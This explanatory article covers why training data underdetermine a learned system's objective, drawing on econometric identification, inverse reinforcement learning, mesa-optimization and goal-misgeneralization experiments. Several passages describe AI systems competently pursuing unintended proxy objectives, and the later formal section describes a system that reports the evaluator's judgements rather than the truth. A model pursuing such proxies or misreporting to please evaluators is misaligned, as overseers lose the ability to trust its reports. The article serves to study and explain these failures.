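# Unidentifiability: why training data underdetermines a learned system's objective

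## What it means for an objective to be unidentifiable

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, a system's objective is unidentifiable when the training data fit more than one candidate equally well. Developers choose a measure of success, and training adjusts the system until it scores highly. The system's objective is whatever its behaviour is then directed at. If several objectives would earn the same high scores, developers cannot tell from the scores which one the system has learned, and the difference may appear only in situations unlike those of training.

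The intended objective is what the designers want the system to pursue. A proxy objective is a different one that agrees with it in training but can differ from it elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. On the training floors, the easiest way to get dust is to clean, so the robot cleans well and scores well. In a house with a potted plant, it may get more by vacuuming up the soil.

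Economists defined "unidentifiable" in the first half of the twentieth century, before the problem arose in AI. Their definition applies to objectives with little change.

### Supply, demand and the first identification problem

In 1914 the economist Henry L. Moore published a statistical study of prices and outputs. For crops he found that a larger output went with a lower price, as on a textbook demand curve. For pig iron he found the reverse, which he took for a different kind of demand law. The editorial *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts the reply Wright made in a review a year later. Wright argued that rainfall moves the supply of crops, so the crop figures may well trace out the demand curve. Rainfall also moves the demand for pig iron, through its effect on business conditions, so the iron figures lie closer to a supply curve. He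 warned that if ironmakers believed Moore and quadrupled their output, expecting the price to rise in proportion, they would be badly disappointed, even though Moore's line fitted the past data.

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the subject, credits Wright's review with what seems to be the first recognition of the problem. *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) makes the general point that whether a fitted curve comes close to demand or to supply depends on which has varied more.

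The difficulty is that every sale lies on both curves at once. Take a market that economists have only ever seen at a price of 10 and a quantity of 100. Writing p for price and q for quantity, two quite different accounts fit it:

| | Demand | Supply | Market today | If supply falls by 20 at every price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | q = 120 − 2p | q = 80 + 2p | price 10, quantity 100 | price 15, quantity 90 |
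| Account B | q = 150 − 5p | q = 50 + 5p | price 10, quantity 100 | price 12, quantity 90 |

In account B, buyers and sellers react far more strongly to price. Another thousand days of data at price 10 would not help distinguish the two accounts. A single day of data after a cut in supply would, but only if it included the price, because both accounts predict the same new quantity.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, showed that observing a fluctuating market, which yields many points instead of one, need not help if demand and supply both shift by random amounts that nobody observes. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and presents the sum as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the sum. Account B can be built from account A in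 this way. Taking 7/4 of A's demand equation minus 3/4 of its supply equation gives B's demand equation, q = 150 − 5p, and swapping the weights gives B's supply equation, q = 50 + 5p. As long as the false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, no statistical analysis of "any number of observations" can detect the substitution.

An extra assumption or a new kind of variation can expose a false equation that mixes supply and demand. If economists know, for instance, that the random shifts in demand and in supply are independent of each other, a mixture will generally violate that assumption. Alternatively, suppose that rainfall affects supply and has no direct effect on demand. A demand equation with some supply mixed into it would then contain rainfall, which does not belong there, so the data pin down the demand curve. They still do not pin down the supply curve, because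 nothing rules out a supply equation with some demand mixed into it. (In the table, the size of the cut is known, which is enough to determine both curves.) Wright had already used the second method in 1928. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) describes how he traced the demand for flaxseed using yield per acre, which depends mainly on the weather.

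The general definition came from Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They call one complete account of the hidden mechanism a structure, and the set of accounts that the investigator considers possible a model. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of observed data. A structure is identifiable if the model contains no other structure equivalent to it. For a single unknown quantity θ, the condition in its modern form is that different values always imply different distributions:

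θ ≠ θ′ implies P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

The definition explains why a larger sample can't resolve unidentifiability. More observations give a more accurate estimate of the distribution, but they can't reveal anything beyond the distribution itself. If two values of θ produce the same distribution, the choice between them is, in the words of Koopmans and Reiersol, "not a possible object of statistical inference".

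An unknown can also be partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data narrow it to a set without singling out one member. When the market is seen only at price 10, for example, the data rule out every pair of curves except those that cross at that point. Because identifiability depends on the model as well as the data, an investigator can always achieve it by assuming more. Koopmans and Reiersol considered this a real temptation and insisted that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, never from a wish to get an answer.

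### From curves to objectives

For a trained system, the hidden structure is the objective and the observations are what the system does in training. Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The environment consists of states, actions and the way actions change states. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and the agent maximizes the total over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

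Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base objective" for the loss or reward by which training selects a system. The selected system might also do some selecting. For example, a neural network might predict the results of many possible plans and carry out the one that ranks highest by an internal criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is a criterion that training found and that produced good results on the training data.

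A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its own objective matches the base objective in new situations as well as on the training data, and pseudo-aligned if the two match only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but an objective that gave a reward of 1 for reaching something red would produce the same rewards in all of these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, a robustly aligned agent goes to the door, while a pseudo-aligned agent goes to the red objects just as skillfully.

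The base objective can also poorly represent what the designers want, but that is a separate problem. The maze agent's base objective is correct, since its designers want it to reach doors and reward it for doing so. The training data still doesn't determine which objective the agent learns.

Hubinger and colleagues trace this openness to two causes. One, illustrated by the red doors, is that the data do not distinguish between the candidate objectives. Each objective that is indistinguishable from the base objective in the training environment is another way for a mesa-optimizer to be pseudo-aligned, so they expect most successful mesa-optimizers to be pseudo-aligned. They compare this to a problem Amin and Singh studied in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

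The other cause is that training selects a system only on its output, which is a problem even when the data are good enough. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is lit. One mesa-optimizer maximizes button presses and another maximizes lamplight. Both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

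Yet the training data do distinguish these objectives. The reward comes ten seconds after the press, when the lamp lights up, so anyone who read the log of presses, light and rewards could work out that the reward is for lighting the lamp. Selection doesn't use that fact, because it compares systems by the reward their actions earn, and here the actions are identical. The mesa-objective therefore remains unidentifiable from performance, even though an econometrician with the whole log would call the base objective identifiable, at least between button and lamp.

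The two causes call for different repairs. Adding some blue doors to the training mazes would separate doors from redness. In the lamp case, the log already contains enough evidence, but training needs either a situation in which the two systems act differently, such as a broken wire, or a signal that depends on more than their actions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss one such signal, training part of the system to predict the reward directly. A predictor that predicts payment at the moment of the press is wrong by ten seconds, and training would correct this error even though it never lost the agent any reward. They add that a learned prediction of reward is still underdetermined away from the training data, so this method would not separate doors from redness.

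All of this assumes that the trained system contains a search process, which is a strong assumption. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is one. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. In 2022 two groups, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, kept the idea of an unintended objective that fits the training data but dropped the requirement of an inner optimizer, so the systems they describe can include policies made up entirely of learned habits. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system received correct feedback in training but competently pursues an unintended objective out of distribution, meaning in kinds of situations that training did not contain.

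The definition depends largely on the word "competent". If an agent wanders aimlessly in the maze with blue doors, it has only failed to generalize, and its behavior is not evidence of any objective. If it instead heads straight for a red box, it has kept its skill but applied it to the wrong thing.

The drawback of the looser definition is that an objective becomes something an observer reads into behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues called this the behavioural objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. Any object has one, but the bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap, which predicts nothing of interest. Attributing an objective is useful only where a short description, such as "goes to red things", correctly predicts what the system will do in places where nobody has yet watched it.

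### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the behavioural idea into a definition and a theorem. The paper is about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about matters its developers cannot observe. In one of its examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer, and every label in the training set is right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say about it are two objectives that both fit these labels perfectly. They give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system with the second objective calls that code correct because the engineer would.

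Even careful labelling leaves open whether an agent learns to be honest or to reproduce the evaluator's judgements, and labelling mistakes can favour the latter. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's marks reproduces the evaluator's judgements rather than answering honestly.

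These results use a definition called goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of training conditions, U the training objective and Ũ some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every condition in S. For example, it is ambiguous between an objective about doors and one about red things as long as all doors are red and nothing else is. Accounts A and B of the market are related in a similar way, with the cut in supply as a condition outside S.

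In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the "training-compatible goal set" as all reward functions under which the trained agent's chosen action is optimal in every state visited during training. The set is large because training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent could not reach. For most purposes, this definition describes the same situation as Friedl and colleagues' definition, but Krakovna and Kramar require only the agent's own actions to be optimal, while Friedl and colleagues require two objectives to have exactly the same set of optimal policies. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions equally good. If ties count as optimal, it belongs to every agent's training-compatible goal set, but it is not ambiguous with a training objective under which some policies perform badly.

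An alternative Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some possible condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. Friedl and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that if the training environment is ambiguous between U and such a Ũ, and the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may output one that pursues Ũ in new conditions. An agent that always maximizes Ũ has a policy that is also optimal for U under every training condition, so it is among the agents that training may output. The condition under which it does badly by U must lie outside S, because inside S the optimal policies are the same.

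So the lemma establishes a possibility without assigning it a probability. It also depends heavily on its second condition, that the training method does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. The paper's abstract states the main result more broadly, for any strategy based on feedback "that depends only on agent behaviour", which on a natural reading is too broad. A method that scores only behaviour can still have an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If that bias reliably favoured the correctness of code over the engineer's opinion, the method would produce the intended system even from perfectly ambiguous labels. With the opposite bias, it would fail every time, despite having the same labels and training score.

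## What behaviour reveals about a reward function

In the basic version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, assumes the policy is optimal, and tries to infer the agent's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit such an observation and found that there are always infinitely many.

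### The condition for an optimal policy

Suppose that the environment has d states and that R is the list of their d rewards. For each action a, Pₐ is a table with d rows and d columns, which gives the probability of moving from one state (the row) to another (the column) when the agent takes a. Pπ is the same kind of table for the policy π, so its row for each state comes from the table of whichever action π chooses there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. I is the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

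(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In the formula, the inverse (I − γPπ)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so (I − γPπ)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts there and follows π. Multiplying these values by Pₐ gives the average value of the next state if the agent takes action a, and multiplying them by Pπ gives the average if it follows its policy. The inequality must hold in every row, so there must be no state in which the agent could raise the average value of the next state by departing from its policy for one step.

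In the smallest interesting case, an agent has two states and can stay or switch. If it always moves to state 2 and stays there, its behaviour is optimal exactly when R(2) ≥ R(1). Assuming the agent is optimal, the behaviour shows that state 2 is at least as good as state 1, but not how large the difference is.

R = 0 always satisfies the condition, because every state then has a value of zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 for any policy. The condition is also linear, so if two reward functions satisfy it, their sum does too. Similarly, Koopmans's mixtures of supply and demand fitted every observation of the market.

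Many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this function quickly, but the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with the rejected candidates.

### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and remove it by convention,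 rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1. They treat constant reward functions such as R = 0 as a special case, which no series of experiments can exclude because any behaviour is optimal under them.

Experimental unidentifiability concerns reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x, wherever it starts. Only x may carry a reward, or another square, y, may carry a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y, 4 steps away, rather than x, 11 steps away.

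That preference puts a limit on the size of the reward. Assume a discount factor of 0.8, no reward on the way, and an agent that stays where it arrives. Going to y earns 0.8⁴R(y)/(1 − 0.8) in total, and going to x earns 0.8¹¹R(x)/(1 − 0.8). If the agent prefers y, then

R(y) ≥ 0.8⁷R(x) ≈ 0.21R(x)

The original maze gives an upper limit on R(y), because an agent that starts on y there leaves it for x. If the squares were 5 steps apart in that maze, similar arithmetic would give R(y) ≤ 0.8⁴R(x), or about 0.41R(x). R(y) would then be partially identifiable, and mazes with other distances would narrow the range further.

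Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can change the environment's transitions at will can find the rewards of d states to within ε using O(log(d/ε)) environments. Their method first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to the other, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at some α, the state's reward is 1 − α on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter searches for this α in all states at once, halving the possible range with each new environment.

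Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best single maze they tried, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5. When the experimenter chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random reached 0.97.

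An observer who can't choose the tasks may never identify the reward function, since the same uninformative task might come up forever. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore counts mistakes instead. A learner acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the learner does worse than optimal by more than ε. The paper's algorithm makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) such mistakes, whatever the tasks, even if it never identifies the reward function. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes can happen, so a long run without any doesn't prove that there will be no more.

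### Present and future rewards

So far, rewards have depended only on the current state. If they can also depend on the next state, many more reward functions become indistinguishable. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns each state a potential and γ is the discount factor. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit this transformation to Ng and colleagues (1999). After discounting, whatever the agent gains on entering a state it loses on leaving it one step later. Only the potential of the starting state is left over a whole path, so the returns of all paths from the same start change by the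 same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, suppose an agent in a maze is rewarded only at a door. Let Φ(s) be minus the number of steps from s to the door, and let γ be close to 1. Shaping then adds about 1 to the reward for each step towards the door and subtracts about 1 for each step away. An agent that maximizes the new reward function behaves exactly like one rewarded only at the door. Changing the maze's layout would not distinguish the two reward functions, provided that the potentials and the discount factor stay the same.

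Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the ambiguity to the way behaviour combines present and future rewards. The agents they study get a small bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often, so its policy shows how much better one action is than another. Even so, the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits:

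f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent may choose an action often because it brings immediate reward or because it leads to states that bring reward later, and the policy reflects only the combined effect.

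A second agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor, or in a different environment, combines the two in different proportions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing both agents determines the reward function up to a constant, provided that their situations differ enough and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The second condition is a substantial restriction, because it rules out explaining the behaviour with a shaping term whose average changes from one environment to the other.

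In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues give a matrix rank condition that a computer can check to determine whether agents differ enough for their behaviour to identify the reward function they share. Agents that differ only in their discount factors do not always meet it. If the state includes something that changes independently of what the agents do, such as the weather, no number of agents is enough. A bonus for every rainy day adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it changes no decision. An observer can learn how a farmer responds to rain but not whether the farmer likes it, though this would matter only if the farmer gained some control over the weather.

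### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave, assuming an unlimited supply:

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
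| Choices with random errors of a known form | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with random errors of a known form | Changes to the rewards of impossible steps |
| Comparisons of the same stretches, without errors | Changes to impossible steps, rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero |

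Comparisons with errors can reveal more about a reward function than perfect comparisons, which give only the order of the options. If people make more errors when two options are close in value, the frequency of errors measures the difference between them. This works only if the errors follow the formula assumed to relate their frequency to the difference in value.

Most of these data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Perfect comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine which gambles are worth taking. Finding an optimal policy in a new environment requires much more information about the rewards. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and each has a reward of 1. Rewards of 101 for A and −99 for B have the same average, so the agent's choices cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the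 probability of A rises to 60% in the new environment, the average is still 1 under the first reward function but 21 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can vary with the next state, the learned rewards can imply any average for actions whose effects have changed even slightly.

Even knowing the reward function might not be enough to predict an agent, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows what the agent maximizes, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two in five training patients have a particular level of blood pressure, and the new patients all take a second drug that holds them at that level. Under one model of the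 disease, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under another, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both models fit the training data perfectly, because those data do not show what happens when a drug changes a patient's natural blood pressure. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so it cannot predict which treatment the system will choose.

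Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the training data narrow what the system might believe. In this case, it might believe that treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the whole range were on one side of zero. Data from more environments narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, the range covers the full scale and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

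### Agents that make mistakes

The results above assume that agents maximize their rewards, apart from random errors of a known form. But people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p represents how they turn wants into actions, including their biases and limitations. The policy is π = p(R), and an observer trying to infer R sees only π.

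Without assumptions about the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a person's behaviour is compatible with any reward function. This is because one possible planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching the person in more environments cannot help. They regard this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to Amin and Singh's two.

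Unidentifiability has serious consequences for an assistant that tries to give people what they want. The assistant's regret is the difference between the best achievable result and the result it achieves, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a "no free lunch" theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret for some reward function.

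Theorems of this type usually lose their force once simpler explanations count as more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
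- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any program that produces a planner and reward function for π needs only a few more lines to compute π itself, and a few more to turn π into one of these explanations. The absurd explanations therefore need be only slightly longer than the shortest one. Any explanation (p, R) also has an opposite that is almost as simple. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). For example, someone who wants to be healthy and acts sensibly behaves just like someone who wants to be ill and consistently does the opposite of what would make them ill.

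The rest of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Their example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, which suggests that behaviour alone cannot determine which explanation is right.

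But a complex explanation can still be the simplest one available. If human behaviour results from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest description of the behaviour might be one that includes both. The argument may also rule out too much, because similar reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories.

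One reply is that physicists can run another experiment when two theories disagree, while an observer who already knows the whole policy has no more experiments to run. Another is that the reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Always choosing the shortest program might still favour the true explanation over its reverse, but only by a small margin, and switching programming languages can change program lengths by more than that. So Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity is an unreliable guide to what people want, but not that it would give the wrong answer.

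People do judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, such as "anchoring is a bias". They call these normative assumptions. It is unclear how many an AI system would need. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough for a system to understand what a bias is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste. The system would then treat psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since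 many biases affect the two differently. This would reduce the number of assumptions needed, but not eliminate them.

### From observed agents to trained systems

IRL concerns what an observer can infer about an existing agent. For alignment, we also need to know which objective a training process will produce. The theorems on IRL describe the candidates for that objective. If a system behaves optimally in training, its behaviour is consistent with exactly those reward functions that satisfy Ng and Russell's condition there. (Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set is a version of this set for the states that the agent visited.) The theorems don't determine which candidate training will select, or even imply that the candidates are equally likely.

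Developers can test the trained system to find out which objective it learned. They are in a better position than a psychologist studying a mouse because they can copy the system, reset it and run it in thousands of environments, somewhat like Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter. But they can only use environments they think of and can build. For instance, moving the walls of the red-door mazes would never separate doors from redness.

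Unexpected behaviour in a test also needs interpretation. An agent that goes to a red box might want red things, or it might want doors and have mistaken the box for one. Developers have to assume that the agent is competent to call the behaviour goal misgeneralization, and that is an assumption about its planner.

Tests can still provide useful limits if developers know something about how the proxy objective relates to the intended one. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has learned its own concept of health. Without any known connection between this concept and the intended measure, the system's behaviour in training gives no information about what it will do elsewhere. But suppose that when the intended measure indicates health, there is at least a 90% probability that the system's concept does too. The advantage the system assigns to treatment 1 must then be between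 −0.64 and 0.82, compared with between −0.4 and 0.8 if it had learned the intended measure exactly.

The same limits apply to any theory about which objectives training tends to produce. If two theories predict different objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every test, the tests can't show which theory is right. For example, the objectives of pressing the button and lighting the lamp lead to the same behaviour in any test where the wire is intact.

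## What decides between objectives that fit equally well

Training produces one system, even when the data fit many objectives. Which system it produces depends on inductive bias and chance, as Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Chance enters, for example, through the random starting values of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Friedl and colleagues proved only that an unintended objective can result. Researchers have had to train systems and observe their behavior to find out what determines which objective they learn.

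### Coins, cheese and shields

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports the first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as skilfully as before.

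Going right, getting the coin, and going to the tall wall at the end of the level had all earned the same rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues needed further tests before they could say that "go right" described the agent better than "go to the wall". They also found that the part of the agent's network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward.

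The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and doing it in more levels helped further.

A few telling examples are not always enough. In a second experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although by then the corner was a poor guide to the cheese's location. Their inductive bias towards the corner outweighed the evidence in the data that the cheese was the goal.

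Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because the agent can achieve it more often. In one game, for example, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

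Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows that an agent can learn a proxy even when the training data contain all the information needed to reject it. The agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, which destroys the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

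The agent had been rewarded for apples but never for shields, so the log was enough to tell the objectives apart, as it was with the button and the lamp. But an agent that overvalued shields still did well in short episodes, so training did little to correct it. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

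Language models can make a similar mistake from a few examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a person for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It followed the pattern in the examples even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

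### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The target's colour and shape never varied separately in training, so choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

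In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated whether neural networks rely more on colour than shape by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the original images for the agent had made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. After they redrew both objects to remove this difference, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

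They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determined the initial parameters and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it, while others still chose the gem.

The likely explanation is how computers store images. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by its red value or its green value, and both work equally well in training. If it uses the green value, the yellow gem and the green line both stand out, and the line also has the familiar shape. If it uses the red value, only the gem stands out. An apparent preference for colour or shape may depend on which of the three values the agent happened to use.

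Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

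These results show why testing is difficult. The researchers' categories were "colour" and "shape", but many agents had apparently learned something narrower than either, which a developer might never think to test. Even if one trained network passes every test, another network trained the same way may have a different objective.

The same problem occurs in systems to which nobody would attribute an objective. Underspecification, a term from D'Amour and colleagues (2020), is a property of a training procedure whose runs with different seeds produce models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently out of distribution. Shortcut learning, which Geirhos and colleagues (2020) described, is a model's reliance on an easy cue that stops working elsewhere, such as a ruler in photographs of malignant skin lesions. Causal confusion, from de Haan and colleagues (2019), occurs when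 a system trained to imitate an expert mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. For example, it might learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is on. In all three cases the system may fail out of distribution, whereas goal misgeneralization requires it to stay competent.

### Predicting objectives from training history

The outcome is partly predictable despite the role of chance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, where each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, and the other 96 then went through a second stage of training with a red or black object as the target. They tested every agent in 276 environments, each containing a different pair of objects, including some with a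 colour or shape the agents had never seen.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they largely did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

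Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with lines and gems. Inductive bias therefore depends on details of the task and the images, so a rule such as "networks prefer colour" does not generalise across experiments.

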